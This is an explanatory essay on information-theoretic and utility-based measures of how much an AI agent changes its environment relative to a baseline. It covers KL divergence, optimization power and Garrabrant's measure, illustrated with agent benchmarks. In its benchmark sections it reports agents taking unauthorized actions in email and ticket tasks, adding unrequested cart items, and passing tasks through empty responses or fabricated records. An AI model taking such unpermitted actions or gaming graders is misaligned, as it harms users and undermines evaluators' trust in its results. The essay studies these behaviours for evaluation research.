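# Measuring how much an AI system steers its environment relative to a baseline

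## What is meant by steering, and what is needed to measure it?

An AI system steers its environment to the extent that what happens with the system in place differs from what would have happened under some other way of acting. People who evaluate AI agents (language models that call tools, edit files and send messages over many steps) want to express that difference as a number. They draw on older ideas from three fields. Control engineers compare controllers that take measurements with controllers that do not, statisticians estimate what a treatment changed, and information theory provides units for the gap between two probability distributions. Most agent evaluations still report a task score, which records whether a required result came about but not how much the system contributed to it.

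In the ComtradeBench test, an agent must download trade records page by page from a mock data service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned set. On its published leaderboard, two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5, and a rule-based script with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, traced the near-tie largely to the scaffold, the fixed program that wraps a model and runs its tool calls. The scaffold handled the retrying, paging, deduplicating and submitting, while the model filled in a template. When they ran seven models inside it on one of the tasks, all seven submitted byte-identical, correct record sets. The leaderboard's scorer was also faulty, giving a fabricated record set the same 0.987 as the true one, but a better scorer alone would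 not have separated the models.

An agent can also score well by doing nothing. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and in 38% of its original airline tasks the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. For these tasks, the grader counts an unchanged database as success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

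These comparisons contain the four things that any measurement of steering needs. The first is a system with a policy, which is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions based on what the system observes. The second is an environment that the system acts on, which has its own dynamics and will reach some result whatever the system does. The third is an outcome variable, the feature of the environment that the evaluator records. Here it is the submitted record set or the final state of the airline's database. The fourth is a baseline policy, whose results stand for what would have happened otherwise. The silent agent is a null policy, meaning one that does nothing. A random policy is another common choice, and the measured amount of steering depends on which baseline the evaluator picks.

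Changing any of the four changes the measured amount of steering. For example, an airline agent that reads the fare rules, explains them and refuses the request leaves the database in the same state as the silent agent does, so its steering of the database is zero, even though its steering of what the customer reads is considerable.

### Two distributions, two interventions

Environments and policies usually involve chance, so the thing to compare is a pair of probability distributions. Write $Y$ for the outcome variable, $\pi$ for the system's policy and $\pi_0$ for the baseline. If the environment starts in state $s$ and the system takes a single action $a$, the outcome distribution under $\pi$ is

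$$P_\pi(y)=\sum_{s,a}P(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(y\mid s,a).$$

Replacing the middle factor with the baseline's $\pi_0(a\mid s)$ and keeping the other two gives $P_0(y)$. For a longer run, the same replacement applies at every step. Steering is the difference between $P_\pi$ and $P_0$.

Each of these distributions describes the results of an intervention, in which someone puts that policy in charge and observes what follows. Logs of past behaviour can give quite different results. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a medical comparison. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones,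 who tend to do well. Reweighting both treatments to the mix of stones among all 700 patients, about half small and half large, gives a success rate of 83% for surgery and 78% for the other procedure.

Even that correction holds only if stone size was the only thing that influenced both treatment choice and recovery. Bottou and colleagues found a similar reversal in click data from the Bing search engine. The likely common cause was what the user wanted, which nobody had recorded. A company that compares the support tickets its AI agent handled with those it didn't runs the same risk if staff give the agent the easy ones.

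An evaluator who can reset the test environment is better placed than the doctors were, because each run can start from the same conditions with a randomly chosen policy. The runs must also not affect one another, which Bottou and colleagues call an isolation assumption. This assumption easily fails outside the laboratory, where users remember what the system did last week.

### Measuring the gap: an example with eight outcomes

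Suppose a run can end in eight ways. Under the baseline policy, each outcome has a 12.5% chance. With the system in charge, one outcome occurs 93% of the time and each of the other seven occurs 1% of the time.

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a single distribution, in bits:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. The baseline in the example has $\log_2 8=3$ bits. The system's outcome distribution has $0.93\times0.105+7\times0.01\times6.644\approx0.56$ bits, most of it from the seven rare endings. So the outcome entropy under the system is about 2.44 bits lower than under the baseline.

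Entropy takes no account of *which* outcome is likely. If the baseline had put 93% on ending 1 and the system put 93% on ending 2, the two entropies would be equal, although the system would have changed nearly everything. A comparison has to set the probabilities side by side, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does so:

$$D(P_\pi\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_y P_\pi(y)\log_2\frac{P_\pi(y)}{P_0(y)}.$$

In the example the favoured ending contributes $0.93\times\log_2(0.93/0.125)=2.693$ bits and the other seven together contribute $-0.255$, for a total of about 2.44. This equals the fall in entropy because the baseline is flat; for any other baseline the two figures can differ. The KL divergence can be read as evidence. If the system is in charge, an observer who uses the endings to judge whether the system or the baseline is in charge gains an average of 2.44 bits per run, equivalent to multiplying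 the odds in favour of the system by about 5.4 each time. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them in the example gives 2.83 bits. The divergence is infinite if the system ever reaches an ending that the baseline never reaches.

Total variation distance is blunter and easier to explain:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_\pi,P_0)=\tfrac12\sum_y\left|P_\pi(y)-P_0(y)\right|.$$

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event. Here that event is the favoured ending, so the distance is $0.93-0.125=0.805$. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and the order of the policies doesn't matter, as Leike (2016) sets out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The average of any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on the recorded outcome can therefore differ by at most 0.805 between these two policies. However, total variation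 saturates near 1. A system that always produces an ending with a baseline probability of one in a thousand has a distance of 0.999 from the baseline. If the baseline probability is one in a million, the distance rises only to 0.999999, while the KL divergence doubles from about 10 bits to about 20.

Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence in natural-log units. In the example, this bound is 0.92. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small change in the expected value of every bounded score of the outcome. A small change in one score's expected value doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, because the rest of the distribution can still change.

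Mutual information concerns two variables instead of two distributions. It is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Suppose a fair coin $X$ decides whether the system or the baseline acts. Someone who has not seen the coin expects the favoured ending 52.75% of the time and each other ending 6.75% of the time, so the entropy of the ending is 2.32 bits. For someone who has seen the coin, the entropy is 0.56 bits if the system acts and 3 bits if the baseline acts, an average of 1.78 bits. The difference, 0.54 bits, is the mutual information between the coin and the ending. Its maximum is 1 bit, the entropy of the coin. The same formula, applied to the environment's state and the system's action, measures how much the action depends on the state. It gives zero for a blind policy, one whose actions are independent of the state.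 Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect later states, is also a mutual information.

### Success, intelligence and goals

A system can steer its environment and still fail its task, or succeed without steering. An airline agent that cancels the wrong passenger's booking fails its task but has steered the database considerably. Some success also requires no skill. *CogArena* (2026) reports that a script pressing random valid keys averages 31.31 on the benchmark's composite score, partly because it always reaches the end of the experiment. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a limiting case of luck, a state "showered with reward regardless of action", in which an agent does very well without steering anything.

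A high steering score doesn't imply intelligence either. The ComtradeBench script came within a point of the frontier models. A three-line script with permission to delete a server's files can steer them a great deal, while a capable model with read-only access can't steer them at all. Ability affects steering only through the actions available and what the environment lets those actions change.

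Many writers take steering to imply a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. It then shows that behaviour alone does little to identify that goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the description "wants the room at 20°", and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Steering as used here doesn't require identifying a goal, because it depends only on whether $P_\pi$ and $P_0$ differ. The broken thermostat steers the room's temperature compared with having no heating. Judging whether it steers *well* requires a preference among outcomes, which Yudkowsky's optimization power adds.

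### Where the system ends

All of this assumes a line between the system and its environment. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) describes a class of cases where there may be no natural place to draw one. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a broader set of starting points, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. A tree also qualifies, because it grows towards its full size and sprouts again after someone cuts it. A billiard table does not, because nudging one ball changes where all of them come to rest. Flint argues that nobody can sort the tree's parts into those that optimize and those that are optimized. Its DNA can't be singled out as the optimizer, because it does nothing without the cell around it.

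To measure steering, we have to divide the system that Flint treats as one whole, because the baseline has to replace some part of it. Suppose his valley, where a ball rolls to the bottom, also contains a robot whose aim is to get the ball there. Normally the ball reaches the bottom with or without the robot, so the robot's steering of the ball's final position is zero. If a barrier blocks the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it, whereas gravity alone would have left the ball stranded. The robot's steering is no longer zero, even though the robot and its policy are the same, because the environment would now produce a different result without it. A review published with Flint's essay adds that an agent, unlike a ball in a valley, can steer a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. This seems right, and a steering figure from a single environment contains no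 information about the others.

Flint also discusses Daniel Filan's puzzle about whether the liver is an optimizer for income, since a person who loses their liver stops earning money. Flint answers that the question is badly posed. The corresponding question about steering does have an answer once a baseline is stated. Compared with having no liver, the liver makes a large difference to the person's bank balance. Any indispensable part will score highly against its own absence, so a high score is no evidence that the decisions happen in that part.

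The steering measured in ComtradeBench also depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model alone and the scaffold is part of the environment, swapping one model for another produces no steering. If the system includes the scaffold and the baseline is a null policy that submits nothing, the steering is about as large as the task allows. Zhang and colleagues also redesigned the test so that the models themselves handled retries, deduplication and submission, and scored the submitted records against the true ones. Mean accuracy over five tasks then ranged from 0.974 for Claude-Fable-5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The zeros reflect a clerical failure to submit usable records more than poor decisions, but the original test had missed these differences between models.

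### Why evaluators want the number

A task score covers what its designers thought to check. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 12.8% of those successful runs the model also made a change the user had not authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, where any change the model made before asking for clarification counted as unauthorized. On the unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%. The test could detect these changes because its designers had specified which changes the user permitted for each task.

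That becomes hard when the environment is large. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) observes that graders' rubrics cannot list in advance every way a task can go wrong, and gives the example of an agent that adds unrequested items to a shopping cart. A measure of steering would instead record a broad slice of the environment under both policies and look for any difference. It could detect the extra item, or a slow drift in what the agent's users read, even if nobody had thought to test for it. Researchers on side effects in reinforcement learning already use this kind of comparison. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), their methods typically penalize an agent for departures from the state or course of events that would have followed if it had taken no action.

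The drawback of this generality is that the work the user asked for also departs from inaction, so it is added to the total in bits, just as the unwanted purchase is.

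## How is steering scored when the system's goal is known?

An evaluator who knows a system's goal can separate wanted from unwanted changes by counting only movement towards outcomes the goal ranks higher. Most proposals for doing this start from optimization power, a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out in two blog posts.

As Yudkowsky (2008) describes it in *Optimization*, the calculation begins by ranking the possible outcomes according to the system's preferences. It also needs a measure over the outcomes, meaning a rule for how much of the total each one takes up. For a finite set, simply counting them will do. The evaluator then adds up the shares of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, which gives the chance that a random draw would do as well. Optimization power is minus the base-two logarithm of that chance:

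$$\mathrm{OP}(y)=-\log_2\sum_{y'\succeq y}P_0(y'),$$

where $y'\succeq y$ means that $y'$ ranks at least as high as $y$. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and the system achieves the second best, two of the eight are at least as good, so the score is $-\log_2(2/8)=2$ bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20.

Yudkowsky's example compares a Toyota Corolla with all the possible arrangements of its atoms, which few evaluators could count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses a default distribution, which describes the results of a null policy or some default action. In the discussion below the post, a commenter imagines a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. If that chance were one in a million, the same work would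 score about 20 bits.

The post scores a whole policy by averaging the scores of individual outcomes over the policy's outcome distribution. In the earlier example of eight outcomes, the baseline is flat and the system reaches one favoured outcome 93% of the time. If that outcome is the best of the eight, the average score is 2.85 bits. If it is the worst, the average is 0.09 bits. The KL divergence from the baseline is 2.44 bits in both cases because, unlike the average score, it doesn't depend on how the outcomes are ranked.

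The baseline policy itself averages 1.09 bits in this example, rather than zero, because it sometimes gets a good ending by chance. With a very large number of finely ranked outcomes, its average approaches $1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44 bits. A system that scores 1.5 bits of optimization power may therefore be doing almost no steering, so evaluators should report the baseline's average next to the system's.

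In his second post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008), Yudkowsky treats the bits as evidence that an optimizer is present, since they measure how surprising the result would be without one. A commenter objected that this repeats a well-known mistake with p-values. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The evidence depends on how probable the actual result is with and without an optimizer, but the bits measure only how probable a result at least that good is without one.

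The ranking also has to be fixed before anyone sees the result. Otherwise, someone could flip a coin 30 times, declare that the resulting string was the goal, and get a score of 30 bits. The post's remedy is to check whether describing the goal shortens the description of what happened. For the coin it doesn't, because stating the goal takes as many bits as it saves.

### Ranking actions and programs

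Yudkowsky noted that judging a mind by uncertain results requires a utility function, not just a ranking of outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, so that averages make sense. One can then count how many of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's.

The C-score, which levin (2018) proposed in *A universal score for optimizers*, is a simple version for a deterministic environment with a finite set of actions $A$:

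$$C(a)=-\log_2\frac{\left|\{a'\in A:\ u(a')\ge u(a)\}\right|}{|A|}.$$

The score is minus the logarithm of the probability that a bot picking actions at random does at least as well as the system. levin wanted a scale on which one could say that AlphaZero is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess.

The score can rise when a game repeats, even if the agent plays no better in later rounds. Suppose an agent names a number from 1 to 10 and receives that number as its payoff. Naming 8 is one of the top 3 of 10 actions, so it scores 1.74 bits. Over two rounds, 15 of the 100 possible pairs total at least 16, so naming 8 twice scores 2.74 bits. Naming 8 every time scores 3.57 bits over three rounds and 4.34 over four. As rounds are added, the average of a random sequence tends to be closer to 5.5, so a smaller share of random sequences average 8 or more.

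Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of AI alignment, suggested in a comment that the bot should draw a random computer program instead of a random sequence of actions, with short programs more likely than long ones. A program that always names 9 would then have the same probability however many rounds there are, and it beats the agent every time. If that probability is one in a million, the agent's score cannot exceed 20 bits.

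Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, give a general form of this idea. Their definition sits inside an elaborate theory of agents that reason about which computations the physical world is running, but without that machinery it amounts to

$$g(\pi)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\!\left[\,\mathbb E_{\pi'}u\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\pi}u\,\right].$$

Here $\xi$ is a distribution over policies, and the expectations are taken over a second distribution, over the worlds the agent might be in. Kosoy and Appel suggest giving more weight to simple policies and simple worlds.

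*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), which uses the measure to infer what a human operator values, implements a very small example and describes two difficulties in choosing the worlds. If the worlds come from an AI's current beliefs, the comparison may start when the agent is about to die and no policy will do well. If simple worlds get most of the weight, the measure favors agents that perform well in extremely simple and unrealistic surroundings.

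A score over actions also depends on how the evaluator lists the actions. An agent with two buttons, one of which works, scores 1 bit for pressing the right one. With 14 more dead buttons, the same press scores 4 bits. Alex Mennen raised this general point in a comment on levin's post, and levin had no firm answer.

Mennen also compared two agents. One chooses from payoffs of 0, 0.9 and 1 and takes the 0.9, and the other chooses from 0, 0.1 and 1 and takes the 0.1. Both score 0.58 bits. levin was inclined to accept this, because in a deterministic game payoffs ranked in the same order describe the same preferences. Mennen replied that an agent with perfect knowledge of its payoffs would have no reason to miss the best one. If agents miss it because they misjudge the consequences, a small error is enough to explain the first agent's choice, but the second agent's requires a large one. The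 sizes of the payoffs therefore matter whenever there is uncertainty, which is normal for an AI agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a known utility function, but it scores the system's decisions. The score is high when the hypothesis that the system is optimizing that function predicts its choices well. It therefore measures how purposeful the behaviour looks, not how much the behaviour changed.

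### High scores on easy problems

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to optimization power as soon as Yudkowsky published it. He pointed out that a tiny target in an enormous space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. In the same discussion, Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the point closest to the origin. If the search space is a ball of radius 1, a program that gets within 1/1,024 of the centre scores 10 bits in one dimension and 1,000 bits in 100 dimensions, although walking downhill solves both. Legg concluded that very simple algorithms on modest hardware could get massive scores without being powerful minds in any reasonable sense.

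Yudkowsky answered that Legg was conflating the difficulty of a problem, the power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used. Once Deep Blue's programmers had finished, they could press a button and have it win as many chess games as they liked. Yudkowsky argued that Kasparov should still be compared with Deep Blue, not with the button press. He proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used.

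The argument resumed in 2012 under Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power*. Armstrong worried that bits measure how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. He saw nothing to fear in an AI whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this mismatch comes from the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1, one bit gets an agent to 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

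Another commenter complained that the measure gives full marks to exhaustive search, a brain-dead algorithm. The reply was that the measure scores a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, so a search that misses the deadline scores zero. A third example is harder to answer. Finding the number $y$ that makes $x+y=z$ takes one subtraction, but every known method can fail to find values that make a long logical formula true. We can set up the two problems so that a random guess has the same chance on each, and then a pocket calculator that solves the first scores as many bits as a machine that solves the second and would transform computer science.

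I think this objection succeeds against using optimization power to measure ability, but it is much weaker against using it to measure steering, because a high steering score doesn't imply intelligence anyway.

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter describes two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world, and the other produces a taco. Measured against all possible worlds, pressing the first button scores vastly higher, even though it takes no more effort. If the baseline is instead a random button press, the gap shrinks to 1 bit versus 0. The commenter anticipated this solution, but thought that choosing the default distribution then became the entire problem.

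### Gambles need more than a ranking

Suppose a system ranks five outcomes A < B < C < D < E. One policy gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. Another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which policy serves the goal better, as a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out. If the outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both policies have an expected utility of 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the second policy is better, 3.0 to 2.4. If A is worth −1 and E stays at 4, the first is better, 2.4 to 2.0.

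Averaged optimization power does rank one policy above the other, but the ranking can change with the baseline even when the preferences stay the same. The baseline probabilities, rather than the goal, determine how much more E scores than D. If all five outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, the first policy averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39. If the baseline ends in A 90% of the time and in each of the others 2.5% of the time, the first averages 4.02 bits and the second 3.19.

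*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that whenever an evaluator averages the bits over uncertain outcomes, or sums them over time, the bits act as a reward function, and the best agent is the one with the highest expected reward. The post gives this as a reason to doubt that a ranking alone is useful at all for measuring optimization.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes two ways to include the utilities in the formula. The first uses the fraction of the baseline's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, the best one accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 that never happens under any policy raises that score to 1.58 bits, although an impossible outcome shouldn't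 affect it. The post says the score falls without limit in such cases, but it actually converges to ordinary optimization power, which ignores the sizes of the utilities.

The second way uses a construction by John Wentworth. It turns utilities into a probability distribution, $M(y)\propto 2^{u(y)}$, and measures how many bits it takes on average to encode the policy's outcomes with a code designed for $M$:

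$$-\sum_y P_\pi(y)\log_2 M(y)=-\mathbb E_\pi u+\text{constant}.$$

A policy that saves one bit of code length has gained exactly one unit of utility. Utilities have no natural unit, so doubling all of them describes the same preferences but doubles the number of bits saved.

### Six conditions and what they leave

A sequel from August 2023 asked whether any utility-based score could do better. It considered scores that depend on the baseline's outcome distribution $P_0$, the policy's distribution $P_\pi$ and a utility function $u$, and set six formal conditions:

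1. The score changes continuously with $P_0$, $P_\pi$ and $u$.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves it unchanged.
4. The score is zero whenever the policy and the baseline have equal expected utility.
5. A policy with higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. If a policy tosses a weighted coin to choose between two others, its score is the weighted average of theirs.

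Together these leave very little. By condition 6, a policy's score is the average of scores for single outcomes. Write $v(y)$ for the score of always reaching $y$. Now take an outcome whose utility lies a fraction $t$ of the way from the worst to the best. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $t$, and otherwise the worst, has the same expected utility. The two must also have the same score, since a slight change in either would make it the better or the worse of the pair (condition 5) and the score can't jump (condition 1). So $v(y)$ also lies a fraction $t$ of the way from $v(\text{worst})$ to $v(\text{best})$. In other words, $v$ is just $u$ times a positive number plus a constant. Condition 4 fixes the constant, and the score has to be

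$$S=k\,(\mathbb E_\pi u-\mathbb E_0u),\qquad k>0.$$

The factor $k$ may depend on the baseline and the utilities but not on the policy. Conditions 2 and 3 only require that doubling the utilities halves $k$ and that adding a constant to them leaves $k$ unchanged. For a given baseline and goal, every such score ranks policies exactly as expected utility does.

The evaluator must still choose a unit for the gain. Dividing the gain by the range between the worst and best utilities satisfies all six conditions for any utility function that isn't constant, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens shrinks every score. A commenter on the earlier post suggested dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. This ignores impossible outcomes and fails only when utility never varies there. It seems the most sensible choice for an evaluator who has real utilities, though its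 scores are in standard deviations rather than bits.

Optimization power violates conditions 1, 4 and 5. The sequel's counterexample to condition 5 uses three outcomes that are equally likely under the baseline, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. A policy that always gets 3 scores $\log_2(3/2)=0.58$ bits. A policy that flips a fair coin between 0 and 4 scores higher, at $\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\log_2 3=0.79$ bits, even though its expected utility is only 2, less than the first policy's 3 and the baseline's 2.33. Condition 1 fails when outcomes tie. The outcome worth 4 scores 1.58 bits when the middle outcome is worth any amount less than 4, but only 0.58 bits when the two are equal.

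The variant that weights outcomes by utility violates the same three conditions. Wentworth's construction violates condition 2. An older idea of Alex Altair's, adapted to this setting, divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility, which violates condition 3. The guaranteed utility of 3 scores 0.29, but adding 100 to every utility lowers that score to 0.007.

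A commenter on the sequel objected to condition 5 with the example of someone who wants income and must choose between a menial job and an armed robbery that pays less. Getting away with the robbery might well be harder, but under condition 5 it must score lower than the job.

### Garrabrant's measure

The sequel's preferred way out gives up condition 6. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested starting from a measure of disturbance that takes no account of goals, and scoring a policy by the *least* disturbance of the baseline that would do at least as well. With KL divergence as the disturbance, a policy that improves on the baseline scores

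$$G=\min_{Q:\ \mathbb E_Qu\,\ge\,\mathbb E_\pi u}D(P_0\,\|\,Q).$$

For the policy that always gets 3, the distribution closest to the baseline with an expected utility of 3 puts probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 on the three outcomes. The score is $\tfrac13\left(\log_2 2+\log_2 1+\log_2\tfrac23\right)=0.138$ bits. The policy's own divergence from the baseline, $D(P_\pi\|P_0)$, is 1.58 bits, so most of what it changed was unnecessary for reaching that expected utility. A policy that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, whose size is the smallest change to the policy's own outcome distribution that would raise its expected utility to the baseline's. The coin flip scores −0.02 bits.

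| Score | Always 3 | Coin flip, 0 or 4 | Baseline itself | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power (bits) | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Utility-weighted variant (bits) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Altair's ratio | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0 | 3 |
| Gain in baseline standard deviations | 0.39 | −0.20 | 0 | none, if the baseline's utility varies |
| Garrabrant's measure (bits) | 0.138 | −0.02 | 0 | 6, and 1 in an extreme case |

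A policy that always reaches the single best outcome gets an infinite score if the baseline sometimes ends elsewhere. The only distribution $Q$ that does as well as the policy puts all its probability on the best outcome. It gives no probability to the other outcomes the baseline reaches, so $D(P_0\|Q)$ is infinite. For example, if the baseline succeeds half the time, a system that succeeds 99% of the time scores 2.33 bits, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores 3.98 bits, and one that never fails scores infinity. A system that raises the success rate from 99.99% to 100% also scores infinity. If the baseline never fails either, the score is zero, a discontinuity that the sequel's proof does not account for. In practice, an agent that passes all fifty of its test runs would get an infinite score if the score were computed from the observed frequencies.

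Swapping the order to $D(Q\|P_0)$ fixes this. With a baseline that succeeds half the time, 99% success scores 0.92 bits and certain success scores 1 bit, which equals its optimization power. But the swap reintroduces the problem with ties. With utilities of 0, 3.99 and 4, always reaching the best outcome scores 1.58 bits, and raising the 3.99 to 4 lowers the score to 0.58 bits.

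## Can steering be scored without knowing the goal?

An evaluator often doesn't know what a system is trying to achieve, or has no reason to trust the stated goal. The evaluator can still compute two scores from just the outcome distributions of the policy, $P_\pi$, and the baseline, $P_0$. Entropy reduction, $H(P_0)-H(P_\pi)$, measures how much more predictable the system makes the outcome. The KL divergence, $D(P_\pi\|P_0)$, measures how far the system moves the probabilities in any direction.

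Suppose the eight outcomes in the earlier example are states of a room, one tidy and one wrecked. Against the flat baseline, a robot that leaves the room tidy 93% of the time, and in each other state 1% of the time, scores 2.44 bits on both measures, and so does a robot that wrecks the room just as reliably.

Now suppose the staff normally keep the room in order, so the baseline is 93% tidy and 1% for each other state. A robot that moves things around at random makes all eight states equally likely. The entropy rises by 2.44 bits, so the entropy reduction is negative, but the KL divergence is

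$$\tfrac18\log_2\frac{0.125}{0.93}+\tfrac78\log_2\frac{0.125}{0.01}\approx 2.83\text{ bits}.$$

| Baseline | Policy | Entropy reduction (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Tidies | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Flat | Wrecks | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 93% tidy | Randomizes | −2.44 | 2.83 |
| 93% tidy | Wrecks | 0 | 6.02 |

A short identity explains the gap between the two columns:

$$D(P_\pi\|P_0)=\big[H(P_0)-H(P_\pi)\big]+\Big[-\sum_y P_\pi(y)\log_2P_0(y)-H(P_0)\Big].$$

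The second bracket is how much more surprising the policy's outcomes are, on average, than the baseline's to someone who expects the baseline. With a flat baseline, every outcome is equally surprising, so this bracket is zero and the two scores agree. For the randomizing robot it is 5.264 bits, and adding the entropy reduction of −2.438 bits gives 2.826 bits.

Scrambling a company's records changes them as surely as deleting them does, so KL divergence is the better score for an evaluator who wants to detect any change at all. Entropy reduction measures only whether the system narrows the environment to fewer states.

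The scores also differ in how much a single choice can add to them. Suppose a button wipes a 100-bit memory of random data. A baseline that presses the button half the time leaves about 51 bits of entropy, and a policy that always presses it leaves none, so this one choice reduces the entropy by about 51 bits. The KL divergence from the baseline is only 1 bit, because the baseline already leaves the memory blank half the time.

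The KL divergence of later outcomes can't exceed the divergence between the choices of the system's policy and the baseline policy, averaged over the situations the system meets and added up over its steps. The environment can reduce the difference between the policies but can't increase it. For example, someone who plays an online game for an hour, with 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, makes 36 million choices. If the baseline is a player who tosses a fair coin for each input, the KL divergence of the game's outcomes is at most 36 million bits. If the baseline never presses a key, there is no such limit, because it gives every keypress a probability of zero.

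### Entropy compared with what?

Some writers measure the fall in entropy from the starting state rather than from the baseline's outcomes. Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* gives the example of building materials that may start in many different places but end up as the same house. This measure needs no baseline policy, but it also counts changes that would have happened anyway. Flint's ball, for instance, loses all the entropy of its position by rolling to the bottom of the valley, even if nobody is steering it.

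Entropy can also fall below its starting level in only part of the world, because the second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. As Daniel C explains, anything that brings order to one part must therefore raise entropy elsewhere, for example by releasing waste heat. An evaluator who recorded everything would never find that entropy had fallen since the start, however well the house turned out.

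### Wentworth's target distribution

Entropy and KL divergence also appear when the goal *is* known. John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the sum of an entropy and a KL divergence. The divergence here is from the target distribution that his construction makes out of the utilities, rather than from a baseline. With finitely many outcomes and any scale factor $\alpha>0$, that target is $M_\alpha(y)\propto2^{\alpha u(y)}$. The average length of a code designed for it falls as expected utility rises, and this length splits into two parts:

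$$-\sum_yP_\pi(y)\log_2M_\alpha(y)=H(P_\pi)+D(P_\pi\|M_\alpha).$$

(The post prints the two distributions in the KL term in the opposite order, a slip that a reviewer pointed out.)

Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and $\alpha=1$. The target probabilities are then 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. A flat baseline needs 1.81 bits on average, made up of 1.58 bits of entropy and 0.22 bits of divergence from the target. A policy that always gets the best outcome needs 0.81 bits, all of it divergence. The policy needs 1 bit fewer than the baseline, but it diverges more from the target because the target assigns 3/7 of the probability to the other two outcomes.

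A commenter pointed out that an agent with full control would put all the probability on the best outcome, so only the entropy term seems to matter, and there is no tradeoff between the two terms. Wentworth replied that the KL term still determines *which* outcome the agent chooses.

Doubling the utilities to 0, 2 and 4 doubles the saving to 2 bits and changes how it divides between entropy and divergence. The target probabilities become 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21. The entropy still falls by 1.58 bits, but the divergence from the target falls by 0.42 bits instead of rising by 0.58. So whether the policy moves towards the target or away from it depends on the scale of the utilities. Wentworth acknowledges that every goal has a family of targets, one for each $\alpha$.

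The entropy term has its own weakness because it depends on which variables the evaluator records. In an example from Wentworth's post, an agent sets a number either by tossing a coin or by rolling a die. Choosing the coin leaves 1 bit of entropy in the number instead of 2.58. But if the coin toss and the die roll both always happen, and the evaluator records both results, the entropy is 3.58 bits whichever one the agent uses. The agent's entropy reduction falls from 1.58 bits to zero even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The KL divergence, by contrast, never falls when the evaluator records additional variables.

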